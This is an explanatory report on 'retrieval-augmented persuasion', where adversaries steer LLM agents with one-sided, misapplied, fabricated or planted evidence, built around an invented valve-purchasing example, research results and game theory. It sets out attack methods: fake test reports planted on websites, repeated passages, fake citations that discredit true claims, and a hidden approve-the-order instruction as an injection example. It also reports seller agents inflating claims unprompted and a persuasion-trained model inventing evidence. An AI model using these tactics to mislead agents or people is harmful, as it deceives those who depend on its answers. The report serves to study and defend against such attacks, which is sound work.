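# Retrieval-augmented persuasion as an attack on LLM agents

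## What retrieval-augmented persuasion is

Retrieval-augmented persuasion is an attack on AI systems that answer questions using outside text. An adversary first chooses a conclusion, then finds or invents material that seems to support it, and argues from that material until another AI model gives the conclusion as its own answer. The material can be a document, a citation, a quotation or a table of measurements. The adversary does not give the model orders or break into any computer. A successful attack looks like ordinary research that happened to reach the wrong result.

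### The systems under attack

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue and answer text. What it learns in training is called its *parametric knowledge*, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge covers nothing more recent than the training data and is patchy on obscure subjects. A model may have plenty of parametric knowledge about industrial valves but none about a valve that went on sale last spring.

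*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) is the usual remedy. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files or the web, and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page written by a stranger as a single sequence of text.

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools, search or messages from other agents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a paper on planting false documents in the sources such systems search, includes tests on agents that follow a common loop called ReAct. In this loop, the agent writes a short thought about what it needs to know, takes an action such as a search, and receives the result as an observation. It repeats these steps until it gives a final answer or reaches its step limit. An agent that runs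 ten searches therefore reads ten batches of other people's text, and each batch can change what it looks for next.

Some agents also talk to each other. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over multiple rounds. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) mostly used three models and three rounds, followed by a majority vote. Debate can only catch mistakes if the models change their answers when given a good reason, and an adversary in the group can exploit that willingness.

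### What the adversary wants and needs

Retrieval-augmented persuasion is a narrow case of what NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an integrity violation. In an integrity violation, an attacker makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. In retrieval-augmented persuasion, the attacker aims to make the *target* (the model or agent under attack) adopt one particular conclusion, rather than to confuse or stall it.

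Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attack worked, but they differ on what counts as working and on which trials to include in the total. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes an experiment in which a misleading advisor agent works with a team-leader agent, and sorts the trials by whether the leader rejected the wrong answer, accepted it or reached no decision. Only acceptance counts as success in the sense used here.

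The adversary needs little access. NIST distinguishes control over a model's training data, control over the model itself, *query access* (the ability to send it input) and *resource control* (the ability to change documents or web pages that it will read while running). Persuasion requires only query access or resource control.

When an adversary sends a message in a conversation, the target can consider who sent it and what the sender stands to gain. This is harder when the adversary places material in a source the target searches, because the target finds the material itself and may not see the adversary's name.

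### One valve, five arguments

An invented example helps distinguish the varieties. A factory's purchasing agent must decide whether a valve, the K-20, is rated for 200 °C. The manufacturer rates it only to 150 °C because the seal softens above that temperature. A seller with a warehouse full of K-20s has its own agent and wants the purchasing agent to conclude that the valve is rated for 200 °C.

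Seller agents can start to exaggerate without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market for software tools in which seller agents were instructed only to compete. They rewrote their product descriptions to appeal to buyer agents, and with every model used as the seller, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could deliver. Inflating a description is less serious than forging a test report, but it is a step in that direction.

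*Rhetorical persuasion* relies on wording, confidence, emotion, length or repetition, with no external material in support. For example, the seller's agent writes that the K-20 is the most trusted valve in its class, that no serious engineer would hesitate, and that the factory will lose its production slot if it delays. When asked for details, it repeats these claims more confidently. Rhetoric alone can work. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sustained persuasive conversation led models to assert that the Earth is flat. Any claim that evidence makes an attack stronger therefore needs a comparison with rhetoric alone.

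**Genuine documents, picked one-sidedly.** Now the seller's agent sends three real documents: a certificate that the K-20's steel body survived 250 °C, a letter from a customer whose K-20s have run on a steam line for six years (at 130 °C, which the letter omits), and a catalogue page that lists the K-20 under "high-temperature valves". It withholds the datasheet, which gives a 150 °C limit. None of the three documents states that the K-20 is rated for 200 °C, but the purchasing agent infers it from them.

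Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, automated this kind of selection with rumours from six public events on Twitter. One model picked out truthful fragments, a second arranged them into a sequence of posts, and a third checked the posts against the source records. In the Sydney café siege example, the posts mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and the target model inferred that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. That figure measures unsupported acceptance rather than error, since a rumour can turn out to be true. Much of the effect came from how the attacker composed and arranged the material. On the one event where the researchers tested a simpler version of the procedure, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure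 and 26.8% when a single agent composed the posts from one prompt.

The manufacturer also makes a sister model, the K-20H, with a different seal and a limit of 230 °C. The seller's agent sends the K-20H datasheet, which is authentic and complete but describes the wrong valve.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested search agents for this mistake. They changed a detail in each benchmark question so that the answer changed, then asked the agent the original question after adding documents that correctly answered the altered one to its search pool. When asked which film officially won Best Picture, for instance, an agent found an accurate note about the film first announced as the winner and gave that film as its answer. Across twelve pairings of a model with a benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at worst. In the worst case, the agent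 gave the altered question's answer in 27% of runs. The documents contained no false statements or commands, so this is about as close as the literature comes to showing the effect of evidence alone. The effect was much smaller than in the Twitter experiment, though the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The one-sided bundle and the sister datasheet are both *misapplied evidence*: true material in support of a conclusion that it does not bear out.

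**An invented test report, cited in a message.** The seller's agent writes that an accredited laboratory ran the K-20 for 500 hours at 210 °C without a leak, and gives a report number and a date. No such report exists. This is *fabricated evidence*, and it relies on *authority bias*, the tendency to believe a claim more because its source seems authoritative, whatever the claim's content. The purchasing agent could ask for the report or look for it. If it does neither, the citation can persuade it even though there is no report.

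The seller puts the same fictitious report on a website that looks like a testing laboratory's. The purchasing agent searches for the K-20 and 200 °C and finds the report. This is *planted evidence*, material placed in a web page, database or agent memory so that the target retrieves it itself. The attack is nasty because the agent distrusted the seller and looked for independent confirmation, as a careful buyer should. The page's style may also make it easier to find. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how readily models change their opinions, cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a text raised its rank in LLM-powered search.

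A fact-check would expose both uses of the invented report, if someone can run one. It would not flag the certificate, the customer's letter or the K-20H datasheet, because all three are true. For these, the purchasing agent has to check whether the material justifies the conclusion.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, built an attack around that gap between truth and warrant. Their attacker leaves the evidence in place and adds one sentence, grounded in the source, that weakens the link between the evidence and the right answer. For the valve, the sentence might be that the 150 °C limit comes from the seal and not from the steel body. That is correct, but the limit still applies to a valve with a soft seal. In one of the tests, the added sentence correctly noted that a piece of code wrote to memory safely. This led a model to declare the code secure, although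 it still had a different flaw.

Given up to ten attempts per question, the attacker overturned an average of 54.9% of initially correct answers in proprietary models and 80.0% in models with downloadable weights. The second figure probably overstates the attack's strength. Half of the questions asked whether code was vulnerable, and the downloadable models answered only 54.4% of those correctly before the attack, when guessing would score about 50%. Many of the correct answers that the attacker overturned were therefore presumably guesses. A check by LLM judges also found fabricated facts in 11.9% of the attack sentences in the ten-attempt medical test, so the "truthful" label is not fully accurate.

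### Three attacks that look similar

If the planted web page had a hidden line telling any AI agent to approve the order in place of the test results, the attack would be *prompt injection*, in which the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads instead of the user's. Injection depends on the model treating data as instructions. Persuasion would still work on a model that never did this, because a test report is data that a purchasing agent ought to use.

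NIST draws the line between prompt injection and persuasion less sharply. It describes *indirect* prompt injection as depending on the attacker's ability to modify outside sources that the model will take in, which is loose enough to include a forged report that contains no instructions. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical test based on whether the adversary wants the model to follow instructions or to accept false evidence. The paper's own attack, Ghostwriter, combines the two by wrapping invented evidence in instructions to use it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents order food for consumers, likewise treats fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection as separate tactics.

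NIST defines *jailbreaking* as an attack meant to get around restrictions on what a model may produce, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. The false answer about the valve, "Yes, it is rated for 200 °C", breaks no such restriction, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse here.

*Corpus poisoning* is a method of delivery in which an attacker slips material, such as a forged report or a hidden command, into a collection that a system searches. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, adds that an attacker can get an agent to retrieve a malicious *tool*, which the agent runs rather than just reads. Evidence can also reach the target without poisoning, as when the seller's agent attaches a datasheet to a message.

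Google DeepMind classifies these attacks differently, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its scheme puts authoritative-sounding content in one class and poisoned documents in another, so the planted valve report would belong in both.

### Why the agent has to listen

A purchasing agent cannot do its job if it defends itself by ignoring outside material and relying on its parametric knowledge, which does not include the K-20's limit. The people who know most about the K-20 are the ones selling it, and even the datasheet that gives the right answer is outside evidence from an interested party.

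A model that sticks to its own answer will sometimes reject a document that is right, even on subjects it knows something about. Even material that misleads one agent can help another. When Zhang and colleagues added their neighbouring-question documents to one benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one case they examined, the model had used the neighbouring answer as a clue to work out its own. With three runs per condition, some of that gain may be noise, but a filter that removed every such document would also have removed the clue.

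### An unsettled name

The phrase "retrieval-augmented persuasion" has no agreed meaning yet, and other names for the same mechanism include "cognitive attack" and "lazy grounding". Similar phrases also refer to different techniques. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), the attacker rewords a claim to make it harder to check and adds no evidence. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval*, Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana (2026) have agents retrieve persuasion strategies. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues built a chatbot that looks up facts to persuade people, for example to adopt healthier habits.

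The adversarial sense of the term grew out of debate experiments in 2024, in which Amayuelas and colleagues simulated RAG by giving the adversary in a group of debating models extra text from relevant web pages. They suspected that a model with more knowledge of a topic would argue more convincingly for the wrong answer.

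## Why evidence should move a rational listener more than rhetoric

A seller can call any valve the most trusted in its class, but a valve with a soft seal will usually leak during a 500-hour test at 210 °C. A listener who knows this has reason to give a genuine report that the valve passed more weight than the boast, however well written the boast is. The more easily someone with a false claim could have produced the same report, the less extra weight it deserves.

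### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information, a listener multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9.

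Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, and an honest arguer would produce a supporting study with probability 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, so the study raises the odds from 1/9 to 12/9, or about 1.33. The claim's probability is then 1.33 / 2.33, or about 0.57, which makes it slightly more likely than not.

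The *weight of evidence* measures the same change on a scale where the weights of separate pieces of evidence add up. It equals logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds. For a listener who follows Bayes' theorem, this is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured it in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm) and found that language models tend to overreact to experimental results. The study above has a weight of 10.8 decibans, which would take a listener from 0.10 to 0.57, or from 0.90 to 0.99. The weight is the same in both cases, although the second listener's probability rises by only 0.09.

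*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its weight is zero and it should not change a listener's belief. Rhetoric can be informative. Among honest engineers, those who write confidently may well be right more often. But confidence is easy to imitate, and as people with false claims imitate it, its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

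### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs nothing and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the standard case. A sender knows something the receiver does not and can send any message regardless of the truth. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone.

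In a lecture recorded for MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor gives the example of an adviser and a decision maker. The truth is a number t, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants to choose t exactly, while the adviser wants a slightly higher number, t plus a fixed bias. Full honesty cannot last, because if the decision maker believed every report, the adviser would add the bias to each one, and the decision maker would have no reason to keep believing them.

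A cruder report can still be credible. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the adviser says only "low" for truths below 0.3 or "high" for truths above it. The decision maker chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so neither report serves the adviser better. If the truth is below 0.3, the adviser prefers to say "low", because saying "high" would raise the decision too far. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even this two-word report is not credible and conveys no information.

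Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that, in equilibrium, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in. Communication can be more informative when the sender and the listener want more similar things.

The valve seller is less credible than the adviser because it wants the purchasing agent to believe the valve's limit is 200 °C, whatever the real limit is. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job candidate, Sally, who wants the demanding, better-paid job whether or not she is able to do it. She would claim high ability either way, so her claim conveys no information. An adversary who picks the conclusion before looking at the facts is in Sally's position, and a listener who knows this should give the adversary's unsupported word no weight.

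### Claims the listener can check

In the opposite case, the speaker may keep quiet or speak vaguely but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what the speaker discloses. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines such a game by the property that each type of speaker has a message only that type can send. For example, the maker of the K-20H can show an authentic datasheet with a 230 °C limit for its valve, which the seller of the K-20 cannot do.

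*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them afterwards. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. A seller with 100 apples gains by saying so, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to disclose too, and so on down, so each seller does best by disclosing the true number.

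Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is bad, so the salesman does best by showing everything. A purchasing agent reasoning like this buyer, given a certificate, a customer's letter and a catalogue page for the K-20, would notice that the datasheet was missing and treat its absence as more informative than any of the documents.

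Evidence should move a rational listener because it can be verified. Grossman argues that if checking is free and a seller still refuses to guarantee a statement, buyers should treat the statement as silence. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world also fails as evidence, because nobody can say what would count as checking it. Grossman adds that when quality is too costly to describe or verify, a guarantee against a visible failure can take the place of verification. For example, a buyer who cannot judge the chemistry of a valve seal can ask the seller to pay if it leaks at 200 °C.

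### A citation that nobody opens

A citation looks like verifiable disclosure, but if nobody opens it, it is cheap talk, because someone making a false claim can type a report number as easily as someone making a true one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models the case between these two, in which a speaker can lie but incurs a penalty for it. A real laboratory that forges a report risks its business, whereas an anonymous seller's agent that does the same risks very little.

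The earlier claim had a prior probability of 0.10. We can now suppose that 20% of arguers would invent a study whether or not the claim is true, and that the listener cannot tell them from the honest 80%.

If the claim is true, the probability of seeing a study is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. If it is false, the probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 0.68 / 0.24 = 2.83. The odds become 2.83 / 9 = 0.31, so the probability that the claim is true rises only to 0.24. With 50% fabricators, the probabilities of seeing a study are 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.525 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.52, and the probability that the claim is true reaches 0.14.

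Suppose the listener now has a check that exposes 90% of invented studies and never rejects a genuine one. With 20% fabricators, the probability of receiving a study that passes is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 if it is false. The likelihood ratio recovers to 8.33, and the probability that the claim is true recovers to 0.48.

| Arguers who would produce a study either way | Check | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Probability after one study |
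|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 10.8 | 0.57 |
| 20% | None | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| 50% | None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 20% | Study passes | 8.3 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Study passes | 4.7 | 6.7 | 0.34 |

A minority of fabricators does so much damage because honest arguers rarely find a study that supports a false claim. When the claim is false, the probability of seeing a supporting study is 0.24, and fabricators account for 0.20 of that. They would do less damage if honest arguers often found such studies, but then studies would be weak evidence even without fabricators.

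More citations do not fix this. Suppose the same arguer sends two studies, and an honest arguer would find each one independently. A listener who trusts everybody multiplies 12 by 12 and gets a probability of 0.94. A listener who allows for 20% fabricators compares the chance of receiving two studies if the claim is true, 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.488, with the chance if it is false, 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 = 0.202, and gets 0.21, slightly lower than after one study. Honest arguers seldom have two studies and fabricators always do, so the second study is mostly evidence that the arguer is a fabricator.

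If two unrelated arguers each present one study, each study has a likelihood ratio of 2.83, and together they raise the probability to 0.47. An adversary therefore gains more by planting the same fabricated finding under two names than by adding more studies under one name, provided the target believes the names are independent.

### True documents, chosen for effect

The same arithmetic applies to an arguer who sends only genuine studies but chooses which ones. Suppose a company has run 20 studies of the claim, each with the probabilities above, and shows one that supports the claim. If the claim is true, the company will almost certainly have a favourable study. If the claim is false, the probability of at least one favourable result in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. The likelihood ratio is about 1.56, so the listener's probability that the claim is true should rise from 0.10 to 0.15.

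This is almost exactly as much evidence as an unchecked study provides when half of all arguers are fabricators, but here every word is true. A listener who thinks this is the only study will still assign the claim a probability of 0.57. If the other 19 studies found against the claim, seeing them would lower that probability to less than one in a million.

Milgrom's theory explains why demanding full disclosure may not be enough. In a second version of the sales game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of the salesman's pieces of data, and in the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many pieces there are and assumes that each unseen one is no better than the worst one shown, and so isn't fooled. Retrieval limits a language model in a similar way, because the software passes on only the best matches for a query. If an adversary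 has filled the collection with favourable material, those matches are the adversary's selection, and the model usually has no information about what they were selected from.

A speaker can start selecting evidence before any exists by choosing which test to run. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the speaker makes this choice, the listener sees how the test works, and the speaker must report the result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%.

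The prosecutor wins more convictions with a less informative investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction if the judge settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. The judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants, 30 of them wrongly, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and has heard nothing false.

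The prosecutor can change how often the judge convicts but not her average belief in guilt. The judge's belief is 0.5 for the 60 flagged defendants and 0 for the other 40, which averages to 0.3, the figure she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication, including cheap talk and selective disclosure, gives the speaker a larger gain.

That result limits how often anyone can persuade a rational listener. If one claim in ten is true and the listener accepts any claim that reaches a probability of 0.5, the best possible arguer can get 20% of claims accepted. These include all the true claims and an equal number of false ones, which is one in nine of the false claims. The limit assumes this mix of true and false claims, so it can't be directly compared with results from an experiment in which the adversary argues only for wrong answers.

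### The cost of refusing to listen

A listener could avoid all this by never updating. In cheap talk that is always an equilibrium, called *babbling*. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make messages informative, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd when the two sides share a language and an interest in the truth. They say people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Milgrom likewise thinks it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore very precise information.

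In the worked example, a listener who never moves from 0.10 rejects every true claim, including valid corrections of its own mistakes. If the arguers are honest, a listener who updates and accepts any claim above 0.5 will accept 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. This listener misjudges 8.5% of all claims, compared with 10% for the one who never updates. The difference is modest because true claims are rare in this example, but it matters more when missing a true claim has serious consequences, as with the claim that the seal softens at 150 °C.

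But with 20% fabricators and no check, a single study raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.24, so the listener who updates rejects the claim, just as the stubborn listener does. Updating still helps if more evidence is coming, because the listener who updates will weigh a second study from an unrelated source starting from 0.24 instead of 0.10.

### What the listener has to know

All these results assume a listener who knows a lot about the situation. The MIT professor said that both sides know the adviser's bias, but that economists have also studied advisers whose bias is hidden. With planted evidence, the agent may not even know who the adviser is.

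The share of fabricators is just as hard to find, and an agent reading a page has no obvious way to estimate it. In the worked example, changing this share alone lowers the figure for the same study from 0.57 to 0.14. A web search for valve reports might return mostly honest pages one day and mostly a competitor's fabrications the next, and an adversary can change the proportion by publishing more.

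Milgrom's full-disclosure result also requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where the buyer cannot tell how many pieces of data the salesman holds, but does not study it himself. A language model reading a stranger's documents is usually in that buyer's position. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge has to know how the investigation worked. Their real-world parallels include clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone, but few web pages list the studies that their owners decided not to run.

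A language model trained to persuade quickly stops meeting the requirement of truthful reporting. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a game loosely based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's. A small model acted as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model acted as juror. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's belief in guilt. When that belief started at 0.1, training increased the prosecutor's invented claims from about one per game to more than six.

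With one prosecutor model, the juror's belief rose by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after it. If the juror's starting belief of 0.1 was accurate, a rational juror's beliefs would have to average out to 0.1, so they could not rise that far on average. Either 0.1 was far too low for these cases or the juror failed to allow for the prosecutor's motives, and the result does not distinguish between these explanations because the researchers chose the starting belief. False information and legitimate tactics such as logical appeal were both among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts, so the result does not isolate the effect of false information either.

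## How models weigh citations and conflicting documents

A purchasing agent that searches for the K-20 valve may find one page that rates it for 200 °C and another that rates it for 150 °C. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, in which a model reads a claim or some documents and no opponent responds. These experiments show which weaknesses models have before an adversary does anything.

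### Relevance counted for more than references

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and from each page kept the passage closest in meaning to the question. The resulting dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages in the version they used with Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat.

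Wan and colleagues gave a model a question with two passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had it answer from those passages alone. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and tested each pair in both orders. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

They then had another model edit the "yes" passages to see what raised the win rate. Some edits added scientific references or made the tone more neutral. Others made the passage more relevant to the question, in the crudest case by adding an opening line naming the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, references and a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

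The opening line should not have affected the models' answers, because anyone can add it to a page on either side. Ignoring the references was more defensible, because a language model had written them into the passages and the models answering the questions could not open them. The result has limits, since the models date from 2023 or earlier and, as *MillStone* points out, the questions can lean towards one answer. Still, it shows that wording can influence a model more than outward signs of evidence, even when the wording is not eloquent.

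### Who said it, and how many times

ConflictingQA left out the websites' names and addresses. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) instead varied only the source. It used invented people, buildings and organisations, so models could not rely on knowledge from training. Each of its 7,440 test pairs consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and measured how far these labels shifted the probability of each answer.

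Eleven of the 13 models, all with downloadable weights, preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. This is authority bias, though it is sensible to mildly prefer a civil registry to an anonymous account when nothing else distinguishes their claims.

Repeating a social media user's table reversed the models' preference for a government table. When the user's table appeared twice and the government's once, preference shifted by 30 points on average, and all 13 models favoured the user's table. Attributing the two copies to different users shifted it by 34 points. Listing both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government table. The effect therefore came mostly from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source.

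A rational listener would do the opposite. The mistake helps an adversary, since getting the same passage retrieved twice is easier than building two credible websites. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. However, the models had to choose an answer immediately, and a model that reasoned in writing first might notice that two tables were identical.

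A model's answers about what it finds credible do not reliably predict its behaviour, so they cannot replace these tests. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues likewise found little relationship between models' ratings of how convincing a passage was and the passage's win rate.

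### A document against what the model knows

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out a common classification of *knowledge conflicts*. An *inter-context* conflict occurs when two retrieved pages disagree. A *context-memory* conflict occurs when a page contradicts something the model learned in training. An *intra-memory* conflict occurs when what the model learned in training is inconsistent, so it answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

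Studies of context-memory conflict have reached opposite conclusions. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, but adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time in one by Xie and colleagues. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposes that the results differ because Longpre's team swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of the passage still fitted the old name, while Xie's team used fluent text written to fit the new answer. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiment did not vary the text's coherence.

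That experiment used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question was preceded by one sentence asserting a wrong answer, with no source or argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

Gaps in the models' knowledge partly explain the false answers. Without the sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%. But these gaps can't fully explain the result. When the message also reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model switched to the false one about 98% of the time, whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong.

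The models were less likely to switch to the document's answer when they had given their own in an earlier turn of the conversation. In that case, Claude switched 85.1% of the time, and 71.7% of the time on the best-known facts. Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The rate of following the document fell to 7.6% for Claude and 6.1% for GPT-5.5, but was still 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. When told to use only the document, every model followed it 100% of the time.

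The original 99% therefore reflects how the models read the task more than what they would defend as true. Someone who puts a sentence in front of a question often wants the answer that the sentence gives. But a RAG system that tells its model to answer only from the retrieved documents requires the same deference, even to planted pages.

A model's resistance to a document depends on the kind of fact in question as well as how well the model knows it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. This is awkward because models most need documents for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not, but the sample was mostly stable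 facts about films and books.

Models also have no obvious internal switch between a document and their own memory. Researchers had identified attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that seemed to favour one source or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which some of these heads swapped roles when the conflict between the sources changed slightly.

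### When a citation makes a true claim less credible

In the experiments so far, the document supplied the false answer. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) varied whether a claim was true separately from whether its citation was real. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, takes 110,282 claims from existing datasets on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The 220,564 prompts are split about evenly among four conditions, which pair a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation. The researchers also tested each claim without a citation.

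Each citation gives an author, a publication and a year in one of 40 sentence patterns. The model cannot read any of the cited work. Three small models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced subset of about 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label for each claim and judged whether each response was a hallucination. The error rates below are the share of responses it judged to be hallucinations, excluding refusals.

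| Model | Error on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation (points) | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Error fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Error fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Error fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | Error rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | Error rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | Error rose |
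| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

With a citation, errors on false claims fell in three models, by between 6.5 points (Claude) and 13.9 points (Llama), and rose by at most 4.6 points in the Gemma and Phi models. The three models that improved on false claims also had the largest increases in errors on true ones, which is consistent with the citation making them more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Gemma and Phi made more errors on both kinds of claim, so the citation seems to have made it harder for them to tell true claims from false ones.

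A fake citation can therefore discredit a true claim as well as support a false one. A seller who wants the purchasing agent to disregard the K-20's 150 °C limit might publish a page that states the limit correctly but credits it to a nonexistent journal article. Khurana and colleagues did not test an agent that could also find the datasheet, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

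If people who invent references mostly argue for false claims, a fake reference is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the claim it accompanies. But it is weak evidence, and it should not count for much when the listener already knows the claim is true.

Real citations also raised error on true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication was not the main problem. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate rose 15.6 points with real citations and 19.6 points with fabricated ones. A citation counted as real if the publication existed. In every condition, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, such as a law review cited for a medical fact. This report calls such citations misapplied evidence, and a reader should find them odd. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7.0% when the citation was also legal and 35.7% when it came from another field.

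The prestige of the cited publication made almost no difference. The researchers sorted 480 publications into four tiers, and error rates differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no steady trend in any model. The position of the citation mattered more, with gaps of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" was usually among the most harmful formats, and giving only an author and a year did the least harm in six models.

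The paper also states that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its own figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek. Gemma erred on 42.2% of false claims with no citation and 24.1% of true claims with fabricated citations. DeepSeek erred on 19.4% and 16.3%, respectively.

### What did the judge count as an error?

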